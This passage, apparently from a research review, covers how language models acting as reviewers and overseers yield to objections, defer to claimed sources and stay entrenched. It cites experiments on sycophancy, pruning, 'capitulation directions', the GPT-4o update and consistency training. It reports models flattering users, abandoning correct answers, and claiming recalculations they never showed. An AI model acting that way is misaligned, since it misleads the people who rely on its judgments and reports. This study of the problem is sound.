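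A model can also reproduce a famous result because the prompt identifies the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave models a version of Asch's line task in which five scripted participants agreed on a wrong answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described an ordinary group task. When the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed the group 83% of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer before giving the wrong one. Two Llama models almost never followed the group under either description.

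Bose also tested whether gpt-oss-120B would continue a project because of money already spent. People show an effect of about 35 percentage points in such experiments, but the model showed essentially none, with or without the label and whatever personality the prompt gave it. The test was easy, because the scenarios said that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective.

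Past spending may influence a model without changing its choice. In all 2,000 responses reported in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model called Jev refused to invest, but the probability it gave to investing rose from 1% to 6–7% when the scenario mentioned earlier spending. A shift of that size might change the choice in a close case. Other tests have found larger effects. According to *CogBias* (2026), Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

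The executive study does support the warning that a developer can push a model towards a bad investment by writing personal stakes into its prompt. Developers should therefore not tell an AI code reviewer that its reputation depends on its past rejections. But the study gives little reason to think that a reviewer without such a prompt will stick to a rejection just because it made it. An experimenter could test this by letting a model reject code changes, then giving it new evidence while adding one pressure at a time, such as a statement that the team counts reversals as errors.

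### How the models compare with people

Working alone, o4-mini gave less to a division after bad results, as did people in the 2018 replication of Staw's experiment, but not Staw's own participants. Models also differ from one another. In a task that measures how long people stick with goals they should abandon, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people, while other models ranged from one extreme of persistence to the other.

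Gemma's tendency to stick with its first answer has a closer human parallel in an experiment described by Kumaran and colleagues. People first chose between two directions for a field of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates leaned towards the choice they had just made. The parallel is less clear for inherited decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people who had inherited a choice they agreed with persisted as much as those who had made it. The dead-end searches similarly held models back whoever had supposedly done them, but Gemma did not show the same tendency to stick with an answer when it came from another model.

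People and models differ most in how they respond to opposition. Fox and Staw's administrators became more committed to their decisions when they faced opposition and their jobs were insecure. People also tend to look for information that supports what they have already chosen, whereas Gemma and GPT-4o gave contrary advice far too much weight. The comparison is rough, because the administrators had to defend a position in front of opponents, while the models received one calm sentence about an adviser's record.

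People make other mistakes with advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants relied too much on advisers who were generally overconfident. They also paid too little attention to changes in an adviser's confidence from one case to the next, which were a good guide to whether the advice was right. A confident programmer might therefore sway both human and AI reviewers, though for different reasons.

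### Hiding the first verdict from a reviewer

If a model overrates its own verdicts, an obvious remedy is to hide the first verdict when asking it to reconsider. Kumaran and colleagues' results show the benefits and drawbacks of doing this. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's. A positive number means the model was too confident.

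| Advice | Gemma 3 12B, answer visible | Gemma 3 12B, answer hidden | GPT-4o, answer visible | GPT-4o, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +21 | 0 | +14 | −15 |
| Agrees | +9 | +5 | +5 | −2 |
| Disagrees | +9 | −30 | −25 | −31 |

Hiding Gemma's answer removed its overconfidence completely when nobody had objected, but made Gemma much worse when it received contrary advice. A visible answer made Gemma too confident and contrary advice lowered its confidence too much, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Hiding the answer removed only the first error. An institution that hid a reviewer's earlier verdicts from them but still passed on the objections could therefore make the reviewer less entrenched but more likely to capitulate.

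Showing GPT-4o its earlier answer would do less good and less harm when that answer is challenged, because the model gave way to contrary advice about as often with the answer visible as with it hidden. Whether a reviewer should see its earlier answer depends on the model, so a developer would need to test the reviewer both ways.

Separating the two steps might avoid the trade-off. A fresh copy of the model could first judge the code without seeing the earlier verdict or the objection. The system would record the copy's confidence before showing it the objection and any evidence it could check. If the objection were only a disagreement from someone with a known track record, the system could calculate the new confidence with the formula instead of asking the model. None of these experiments tested this procedure, and GPT-4o's result with no advice suggests that some models would be underconfident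 even at the first step.

Hiding a verdict can also discard good evidence. In the latitude task, the first answer was a single letter with no reasoning, which the model could work out again after it was deleted. But the reviewer of the order-lookup code may have run the attack and retrieved another customer's order. If so, the new reviewer needs the record of that test to repeat the attack and see whether it still works, even though the record will reveal the first verdict.

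## Experiments that separate evidence from insistence

A model may change its verdict because it found a mistake or because somebody insisted, and a flip rate does not distinguish the two. It also includes changes that would have happened without any objection, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked again.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, removed those chance changes by running each conversation twice. A conversation consisted of a question, the model's answer, one line from a user and a request to answer again. A matched copy left out the user's line and was otherwise identical. The effect of the line is then:

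Share of answers that change with the line − share that change without it

The correction can be large, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on long arithmetic problems when nobody had objected. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Stating an opinion and disputing an answer

Most of the replays used 240 short stories in which a narrator describes an action and the model judges whether it was wrong or acceptable. The researchers did not treat either answer as correct, so these replays measure how much a line changes the model's judgments, not whether it improves them.

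Some users stated the opposite opinion ("I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong"), while others only disputed the answer ("I don't think your answer is right"). When there are just two possible answers, these lines contain almost the same information. They nevertheless moved different models, as these effects in percentage points show:

| Model | Opposite opinion | Dispute |
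|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models ranked in much the same order across different wordings of an opinion, and also across different wordings of a dispute. But the opinion rankings were unrelated to the dispute rankings, with an average correlation of −0.01. A developer who tests a code reviewer only by disputing its verdicts therefore learns little about how it will respond to a programmer who says the code is safe. The opinions also sounded more confident than some of the disputes, so the experiment can't show whether the rankings differed because the opinions named an answer.

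Rudeness had little effect. The lines "Your answer is so stupid" and "You are so stupid" moved the models by 2 or 3 points on average, compared with 12 or 13 for the opinions. Other kinds of displeasure may affect some models more. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, compared plain doubt with messages from a user who was upset or disappointed by a correct answer to a trivia question. Llama 3.1 8B gave in only to the emotional message on 45 questions and only to plain doubt on 19. For Qwen2.5 7B, the numbers were 15 and 49.

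The form of the final question also affects the answer. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no, pressure made the models more likely to answer "no" whatever the question was. A consistent model's "yes" rates for "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?" should add up to 100%. After a user claimed to be certain, the total for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 26 points. If a model reviewing code has the same tendency, an objection could make it answer "no" to both "is this code unsafe?" and "is this code safe?". A developer could ask for the verdict in words instead of a yes or no, or ask both questions and look for contradictions.

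### Answers the model was already unsure of

Huang and Zhang asked each model about every story 21 times before applying any pressure. They then compared stories on which all 21 answers agreed with stories on which at least four answers differed from the majority. The effect of the opposite opinion was about 40 points larger on the uncertain stories, and the effect of the dispute was about 37 points larger.

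Much of that difference is reasonable, because a close call takes less to overturn. Changing answers that had been the same 21 times is harder to defend. In Claude Sonnet 5, these answers changed 17.5 percentage points more often after one sentence of unsupported opinion. Because most stories were clear to the models, these apparently settled answers accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

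A model can also be much less stable in close cases than it is on average. The effect on Claude Sonnet 5 was 25.5 points across all the stories but 91.7 points on the ten it was least sure about. Objections may therefore have the most influence in the cases that most need an overseer's judgement.

### Recalculating or giving way

Huang and Zhang tested six of the models on arithmetic problems, which have correct answers, so they could check whether an objection had made a model more accurate. In each problem, a short program updates two counters by fixed rules, and the model's task is to determine whether one counter is above or below a given number after many rounds.

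Although the user supplied no evidence, an objection often led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce some by redoing the calculation. It wrote out working in 15% of its replies when nobody had objected and in 70–91% after four of the six polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working ended on the right side. The opposite opinion affected the model's wrong answers 51 points more than its right ones, and the dispute affected them 65 points more.

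Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working. In one replay, the counter was at 87 after 54 rounds, and the model had correctly answered that it was below 93.5, although it gave the value as 93. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the model announced a careful recalculation but showed none, and it gave a new value of 94, on the wrong side of 93.5. Across the problems, the user's opinion affected the model's right answers 16.5 points more than its wrong ones.

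On this evidence, a developer could let Sonnet 4.6 reconsider after a bare objection but should not let Haiku 4.5 do so. Even Sonnet 4.6 became less careful when the user claimed to be certain. It showed its working in only 43% of those replies, and it switched answers without showing any working far more often.

Showing a full calculation can make a model less likely to abandon a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers with their own. When the replacement contained a complete and correct calculation, objections made the model abandon the right answer only 4–6 percentage points more often, compared with 17–32 points when it contained just the value and the verdict. They then put one error into the calculation and carried it through to a wrong answer. The model corrected 57% of these answers after a dispute and 38% after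 "Are you sure?" Measured against the matched copies, the dispute prompted 29 points fewer corrections than when the model saw only the wrong value and verdict, and "Are you sure?" prompted 41 points fewer.

On a new set of problems, the protection for wrong calculations appeared again, but the protection for correct ones was less clear. A reviewer who reads earlier notes may therefore defend the notes' conclusion whether or not it is correct.

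At the other extreme, GPT-6 Astra changed only two of 24,000 answers about the stories when it saw its original answers. It resisted insistence very well, but the users never offered a reason to change, so a model that ignored every objection, including correct ones, would have done just as well.

### Changing who makes the claim

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models that defer to a user also defer to other people and sources. They define in-context updating as revising an answer in response to information in the conversation, which includes both accepting a good correction and giving in to a false claim.

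Researchers gave four recent models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a sentence supporting a wrong option. To make the wrong option tempting, they chose the one another model found most plausible. The sentence was the same each time except for the source of the claim, which could be the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In a separate test, they said the source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

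The models followed the user's false claims, but they followed apparently credible sources much more often. They accepted a source's answer more often when its stated accuracy was higher. The user's own opinion influenced them more than a friend's opinion that the user passed on. When the user and a professor supported different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually chose the professor's.

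These responses are partly sensible, because a textbook deserves more weight than a guess. But the models could not verify that the professor existed or that the source's record was real. Shapira and colleagues also gave them a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer. That answer was very persuasive, and for most of the models it was almost as persuasive when the user only reported that the tool had returned it.

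A programmer who writes "the test passed" might therefore sway an AI reviewer nearly as much as the actual test result would. Unless the reviewer runs the test, an invented result could change its verdict.

### Resisting users and listening to sources

Shapira and colleagues then compared how often each model adopted an answer suggested by a user with how often it adopted one from a source described as trustworthy. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right, and in the other half the reverse was true.

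| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test that measured only deference to users would favour Opus 5, the more resistant model. But Opus 5 also ignored most of the textbooks, experts and tools, even when they would have corrected its mistake. Its rates of adopting answers from users and from credible sources were only 6 points apart, compared with 20 points for Sonnet 5, so it distinguished less between the two. That doesn't make Sonnet 5 the better overseer, because it adopted 98% of the credible source's answers, including nearly all of the wrong ones.

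The same trade-off appeared when Shapira and colleagues tried to make a single model less sycophantic. They used instructions that mentioned only the user, and in two small open models they also altered internal activity. These measures reduced deference to credible sources as well as to users, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four recent models and 0.90 for the open ones). One instruction cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in to users from 57% to 22%, but its score on a broad exam also fell, from 57% to 36%.

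Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found a similar pattern when models faced scripted groups of peers. They tried six methods on three datasets, and each method traded resistance to the group against willingness to learn from it. An instruction they wrote to escape the trade-off did no better. Models did disagree with the group when they could check the answer independently, so Hussain and Nielbo recommend giving models a way to check instead of another instruction to stand firm.

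The trade-off differs between models. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) challenged models' right answers with bare insistence and their wrong answers with a reference note containing relevant facts. Qwen3 8B was far better than Llama 3.1 8B at resisting insistence and only slightly worse at using evidence. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3 gave up 17.1% of its right answers and corrected 53.7% of its wrong ones, while Llama gave up 70.5% and corrected 60.7%.

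The type of evidence may explain why these results look more hopeful than those for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. A reference note gives the model something to read and reason about, whereas the professor in Shapira and colleagues' study only asserted an answer. Models may be better at telling facts from insistence than at deciding which of two unsupported assertions to trust.

The models still paid too much attention to who was speaking. When Ma and colleagues presented the same note as the user's own opinion, Qwen3 corrected only 40.0% of its wrong answers, and the other three models also corrected fewer of theirs. An overseer that discounts facts because an objector supplied them is moving towards entrenchment. Training Llama to resist pressure also produced the trade-off, reducing its unwarranted changes on a fact-checking dataset by 33 points but its useful corrections by about 50.

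### Removing the weights behind deference

If resisting users and listening to sources depend on the same parts of a model, a change that affects one should affect the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this by removing a few weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

To choose the weights, they collected 512 conversations for each model in which it had given in to an unsupported claim or doubt. They estimated how setting each weight w to zero would change the loss ℓ, a measure that rises as the model's reply becomes less probable:

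Predicted change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

The derivative ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −w, so multiplying the two estimates the resulting change in loss. A large positive product means that removing the weight should make the model less likely to give in. The researchers ran a similar calculation on ordinary questions and instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most for those. From the model's billions of weights, they then set 1,000 of the highest-scoring unprotected ones to zero. None of the conversations used for this selection contained a claim from a reliable source.

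Llama's flip rate fell from 57% to 38% and Qwen's from 51% to 29% on new questions with the original forms of pressure. The effect extended to kinds of pressure the researchers had not used to select the weights. When a user gave an argument for a wrong answer, Llama's rate fell from 90% to 55%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location changed almost nothing. Both models kept most of their general abilities, although Qwen lost about four points on a broad exam.

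But the models also became less responsive to good corrections. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a claim moved the logarithm of the odds of the answer it supported. The table shows how much of that movement disappeared after they removed the weights:

| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 53% | 25% |
| User gives the right answer | 50% | 30% |
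| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 40% | 36% |
| User gives a wrong answer | 35% | 42% |

In Llama, the procedure reduced the influence of useful corrections more than that of the false claims it was meant to stop. A correct claim from a reliable source had typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 460, but afterwards by only about 17. In Qwen, the procedure reduced the influence of false claims more than that of true ones, so how much useful correction is lost in resisting false claims depends on the model.

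The researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no users involved. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection, compared with 70–85% when the original selection was repeated with different examples. Deferring to users and learning from sources therefore seem to use some of the same weights without being the same process. Ma and colleagues also found substantial overlap between the components involved in giving in and those involved in using evidence.

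### Whether models are seeking approval

Researchers have usually explained sycophancy as a way of gaining approval. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings teaches a model to agree. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a model often gives in because it treats the user's statement as stronger evidence than it is.

If models agree in order to please the user, they should agree less when the user will never see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see their answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. They told the models in both cases that the score depended only on factual accuracy. The user's false claim had about the same influence on the answers in both cases. The models could distinguish the two situations, because they used this information correctly in a separate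 task where certain points were available only if the user received the reply.

This is good evidence against the idea that a model knows the right answer and hides it to please the person reading, but weaker evidence about where the tendency came from. A model could have learned to agree because training rewarded it, then kept the habit when nobody was there to approve. Dorison and colleagues suggested something similar about people, who persisted with failing projects as often in private as in front of an observer. A user also influenced the model more than a friend did, which suggests that the user has some special status.

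*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) gives another reason not to treat all deference as one process. Kumar and Chopra tested eight models, and in seven of them a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" led the model to abandon between 45% and 88% of its correct answers. They then examined the internal activity of some of the models, which is a long list of numbers at each stage of processing. Averaging the difference between the lists recorded in two situations gives a direction, and researchers can remove that direction from the activity to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

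In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, removing the direction associated with sources reduced deference to a wrong source by 70 points but deference to a wrong user by only 17. Removing the direction associated with users reduced deference to the user by 42 points and to the source by 11. Two other models showed the same pattern. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' result, because the two kinds of deference could share a third of the selected weights and still rely on separate processes. It also suggests that developers may eventually be able to reduce deference to users without losing as much deference to sources. But the experiments tested only wrong claims, so they don't show how many useful corrections the models would still have accepted.

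An overseer would make different changes depending on which account is right. Telling an AI reviewer that the programmer won't see its answer probably wouldn't make it firmer. Separating what the programmer has shown from what they have only asserted may help more.

### Medical answers under repeated doubt

The most worrying result comes from medicine, where many models abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 897 clinical cases that required a diagnosis and 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about medical research. One of the ten, o4-mini, also wrote four objections for each conversation. The first expressed mild confusion, the second restated a misconception, the third offered a personal anecdote, and the fourth questioned the AI's credibility.

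On the research questions, the five OpenAI models abandoned 88–98% of their right answers and 68–87% of their wrong ones by the fourth objection. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones, so its wrong answers were only 0.77 times as likely to change as its right ones. Wrong answers were more likely to change than right ones for Dutta and Moharir's judges (a ratio of 1.2) and in *Challenging the Evaluator* (1.4).

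Kim and colleagues also divided the share of wrong answers each model kept by the share of right answers it kept. A value above 1 means the model kept wrong answers more often than right ones. The Gemini models scored between 1.1 and 1.9, and the OpenAI models between 1.8 and 5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only one of the ten models to score below 1, at 0.7, though it gave up most of its right answers as well as most of its wrong ones.

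The researchers interpret the pattern as misplaced confidence, but part of it may come from the answer "maybe". They noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stick with it. If "maybe" was usually wrong, and hard to argue against because it already allows for some doubt, the models would keep wrong answers more often for that reason alone. GPT-4.1 fits this explanation, since it had the highest ratio and initially answered only 40% of the questions correctly. Breaking the results down by first answer would help test this explanation.

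Model size may also matter. Aamir and Bin Adil found that pushback made the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, lose 17.9% of its right answers and correct 3.6% of its wrong ones. The largest, with 14 billion, lost 15.1% and corrected 22.9%. Llama models followed a similar trend. But size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5, a much more capable model, still gave up its right answers more readily in the medical test.

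The clinical results also varied greatly with the type of question. After four objections, GPT-5 kept 83% of its diagnoses but only 17% of its answers to the research questions. The Gemini models kept 81–94% of their diagnoses and 35–50% of their research answers. An open-ended diagnosis may give a model more room to qualify and defend its position. This is a reason to ask an AI reviewer to explain its finding as well as answer "approve" or "reject", although an explanation can also make an error harder to correct.

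Claude models did especially badly on the diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 56% after the first objection, which was only mild confusion or a request for clarification. The researchers turned off the Claude models' extended reasoning and limited their replies to 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so other settings might produce better results. They also used o4-mini to decide whether an answer had changed. When they replaced o4-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro for both of its jobs on 500 diagnoses, all the models appeared firmer, but the companies' general ranking stayed the same.

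There was no matched control without objections, so some of the answers may have changed anyway. An anecdote or a restated belief may also contain a little evidence, though rarely enough to justify changing a diagnosis. Neither problem explains why right answers were more likely to change than wrong ones. In a clinic, this pattern would mean losing the warnings patients most need to hear, such as an abnormal test result in somebody who feels well.

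### Looking for capitulation inside a model

If a model's internal activity showed that it was about to give in, a developer could watch for that sign or try to remove it. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a "capitulation direction" in two studies. In pairs of conversations about the same question, they compared the activity just before a model abandoned a right answer with the activity just before it kept one.

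They scored each direction by how often it correctly ranked a random pair of conversations, one of each kind. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect direction would score 1. They decided in advance that a direction scoring below 0.70 was too weak to use. They tested each direction on questions they hadn't used to find it. To check the method, they also used it to look for a direction that showed only whether the user had objected, and that direction scored 1 in every model.

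The smaller study, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), found no direction strong enough to use. The best scores were 0.582 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.548 for Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen had scored 0.81 in an early result, but the researchers measured it on the same 52 conversations they used to find the direction. Each conversation supplied 1,536 numbers, so some combination of them could separate almost any two groups by chance. On new questions, the score dropped to 0.53.

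The larger study covered eight models, and only the three largest reached 0.70. Qwen2.5 scored 0.778 with 7 billion weights and 0.720 with 14 billion, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.710. The other five models had three billion weights or fewer.

The two studies are consistent. The larger study retested both of the original small models and still found no usable direction in either. The smaller study had stated that larger models might be different. Together they suggest that a usable direction appears somewhere between 3 and 8 billion weights in these two model families.

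Finding a direction doesn't prove that it causes a model to give in. When Aamir and Bin Adil removed it from Qwen2.5 7B, the share of right answers that the model abandoned fell by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. They detected no effect when they removed the direction from Llama 3.1 8B, and they did not run the test on the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Every comparison also paired different kinds of objection, so the direction may partly reflect their wording.

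A score of 0.778 is too low for a standalone alarm, but it might be enough to select some verdicts for a second check. Removing the direction is riskier. Aamir and Bin Adil reported its effect only on right answers, and pruning affected useful corrections in Llama, so a developer should first test whether the altered model still changes its wrong answers.

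## Training AI overseers to respond to evidence

Training can shape how a model responds to objections, as can later instructions and edits to its internal activity. Some common training methods reward the model for giving in.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers often train assistants on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer then trains a preference model to predict which answer people will pick, and the assistant learns to produce answers that this model scores highly.

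*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that this process rewards agreement. All five assistants tested were sycophantic, and people in existing preference data were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

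The preference now looks weaker than that account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded 41,783 examples from three human preference datasets and noted whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

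The gap was often largest when the user's claim was valid and agreement was appropriate. The exceptions depended on who gave the ratings. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

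An AI judge can also reward agreement when its scores guide another model's training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model in two ways, with judges instructed either to emphasise these values or to suppress them. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judges emphasised them. The effect was small even though the values were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. Still, a developer who rewards a code reviewer for being supportive should check whether it has also become more lenient.

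### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

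Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call". Users might like a flattering model at least as much as a sound one, so their approval was poor evidence against the testers' doubts.

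OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI then promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. Anthropic's code reviewer, tuned on similar feedback, could become sycophantic in the same way.

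### When yielding appears during training

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining), then teach it to answer well (post-training), usually with example answers followed by preference comparisons. If preference training were the only cause of models yielding to users, they should begin to do so only near the end of training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved copies of 30 open models from different stages of training.

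One study used short moral accounts, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict, making it "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other. A user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The main measure was how much more often the model dropped the first verdict after the opinion than after the remark.

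Most of the models yielded to the user's opinion before post-training began. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of that opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers added examples of instructions late in pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded in the earliest copy tested. Apertus 8B yielded little until training on example answers raised the effect from 10 points to 27. Post-training as a whole raised the effect in some models and lowered it in others, by a median of 11 points. Preference training therefore seems to adjust a tendency that usually already exists. The public copies don't show which part of training creates it, because the data, methods and length of training change together.

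Post-training mostly determines which questions a model yields on. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant share a Llama base model. In the peanut story, the user's opinion raised the chance of a dropped verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model. A developer therefore can't assume that a code reviewer has the same weak points as another model built on the same base. Huang and Cai counted every dropped verdict, including verdicts that were wrong, so they measured how much the models yielded and not whether the models should have yielded.

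### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

One remedy is to train a model to answer as though the user had expressed no opinion. At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a line in which the user favoured a wrong answer. They trained the model to give its original answer anyway, by minimising:

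Loss = −log P(original answer | question with the user's opinion added)

The loss falls as the original answer becomes more probable. In a second method, they trained the model's internal activity on the altered question to match its activity on the plain one. The table shows how often three of the five models avoided the user's wrong answer on a broad exam:

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on internal activity |
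|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% |

These models' accuracy on the plain questions changed by less than three points. But Irpan and colleagues did not measure whether the models change their answers when they have good reason to, because the users in their test only suggested wrong answers.

The method could train a model to become entrenched if it were applied to real objections. If the added line contained the digits-only filter and its passing test, the training would still push the model to repeat its original rejection, because the method copies the model's first answer regardless of what the user added. It would also preserve any mistake in that answer. A developer could safely use the method only with lines that contain no information.

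The researchers warn that models may learn to ignore too much. They also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one set of disguised requests, the attacks' success rate fell from 68% to 3%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, dropping from 98% to 73% on one test. The researchers expect that adding these harmless requests to the training data would reduce this problem. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), Africa and Mani found that consistency training can make a model's existing misalignment worse.

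Resistance to one kind of pressure may also transfer poorly to another. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a different training method reduced sycophancy by 15–17 points in five models when the user's question hinted at an answer. It reduced sycophancy by only 0–4 points when the user challenged the model in a follow-up, which is the kind of pressure an overseer faces after an intervention.

### Training on good and bad persuasion together

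Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, rewarded models for changing wrong answers as well as for keeping right ones. They had two small models debate trivia questions with known answers. At each turn, they generated several alternative replies by telling a model to argue from logic, emotion or credibility, or to be receptive or resistant. This produced a branching tree of possible conversations, which they scored from the end backwards:

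Score of a reply = 1 if its answer is right (otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies to it

A reply that says only "I disagree" therefore earns two points if two right answers follow from it. Of any two replies to the same message, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred example. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. They balanced the examples between resisting and accepting persuasion, and trained other copies of the model on only one kind for comparison.

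The results for Llama 3.1 70B on new trivia conversations were:

| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Training only on resistance left the 70B model almost unable to accept a correction. It also didn't help the model keep right answers, perhaps because some copies had learned to refuse to answer. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same training doubled the share of right answers kept, from 27% to 55%, but cut the share of corrections accepted from 59% to 19%. Training only on acceptance made the 70B model easier to mislead.

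A test of resistance alone would have missed this failure. When a user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell by 33 points and the resistance-only model's fell by 0.4. But the resistance-only model started at 44% accuracy, compared with 73% for the untrained one. The model trained on both kinds of example stayed at about 73%.

Both Llama models got better at keeping right answers and at correcting wrong ones, so more resistance does not always reduce useful updating, although other experiments have usually found a trade-off between the two. Mistral 7B kept far more right answers after balanced training but corrected slightly fewer wrong ones. Balanced training also helped when the 70B model worked with a weaker partner. An untrained pair was 8.7 points less accurate when the stronger model spoke first, because the weaker one then often talked it out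 of right answers, and training removed most of that difference.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured corrections, but they scored each change by whether the final answer was right, not by whether the argument justified it. Their analysis of the trained 8B model suggests that it gave the arguments little weight. They could predict 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the proposed one. Including the apparent confidence of the two speakers didn't significantly improve the predictions.

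Comparing plausibility works for trivia because a model often recognises a right answer it failed to produce. It would help less with the hidden filter, since a code reviewer cannot recognise a file it has never seen.

### Separating belief from deference

Many interventions concern questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a post is abusive. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for right answers by testing a model against its own stated beliefs. The researchers ask the model how probable a claim X is, how probable some evidence E would be if X were true, and how probable E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to X after seeing E. If the model's three answers are 60%, 50% and 25%, the result is (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25), or 75%. The researchers compare this figure with the probability the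 model actually states after seeing E.

The researchers then add an opinion in favour of X, attributed either to a named stranger or to the user. A stranger's opinion could be some evidence, so a model may reasonably respond to it. If the model shifts further towards X when the opinion comes from the user, they count the extra shift as sycophancy.

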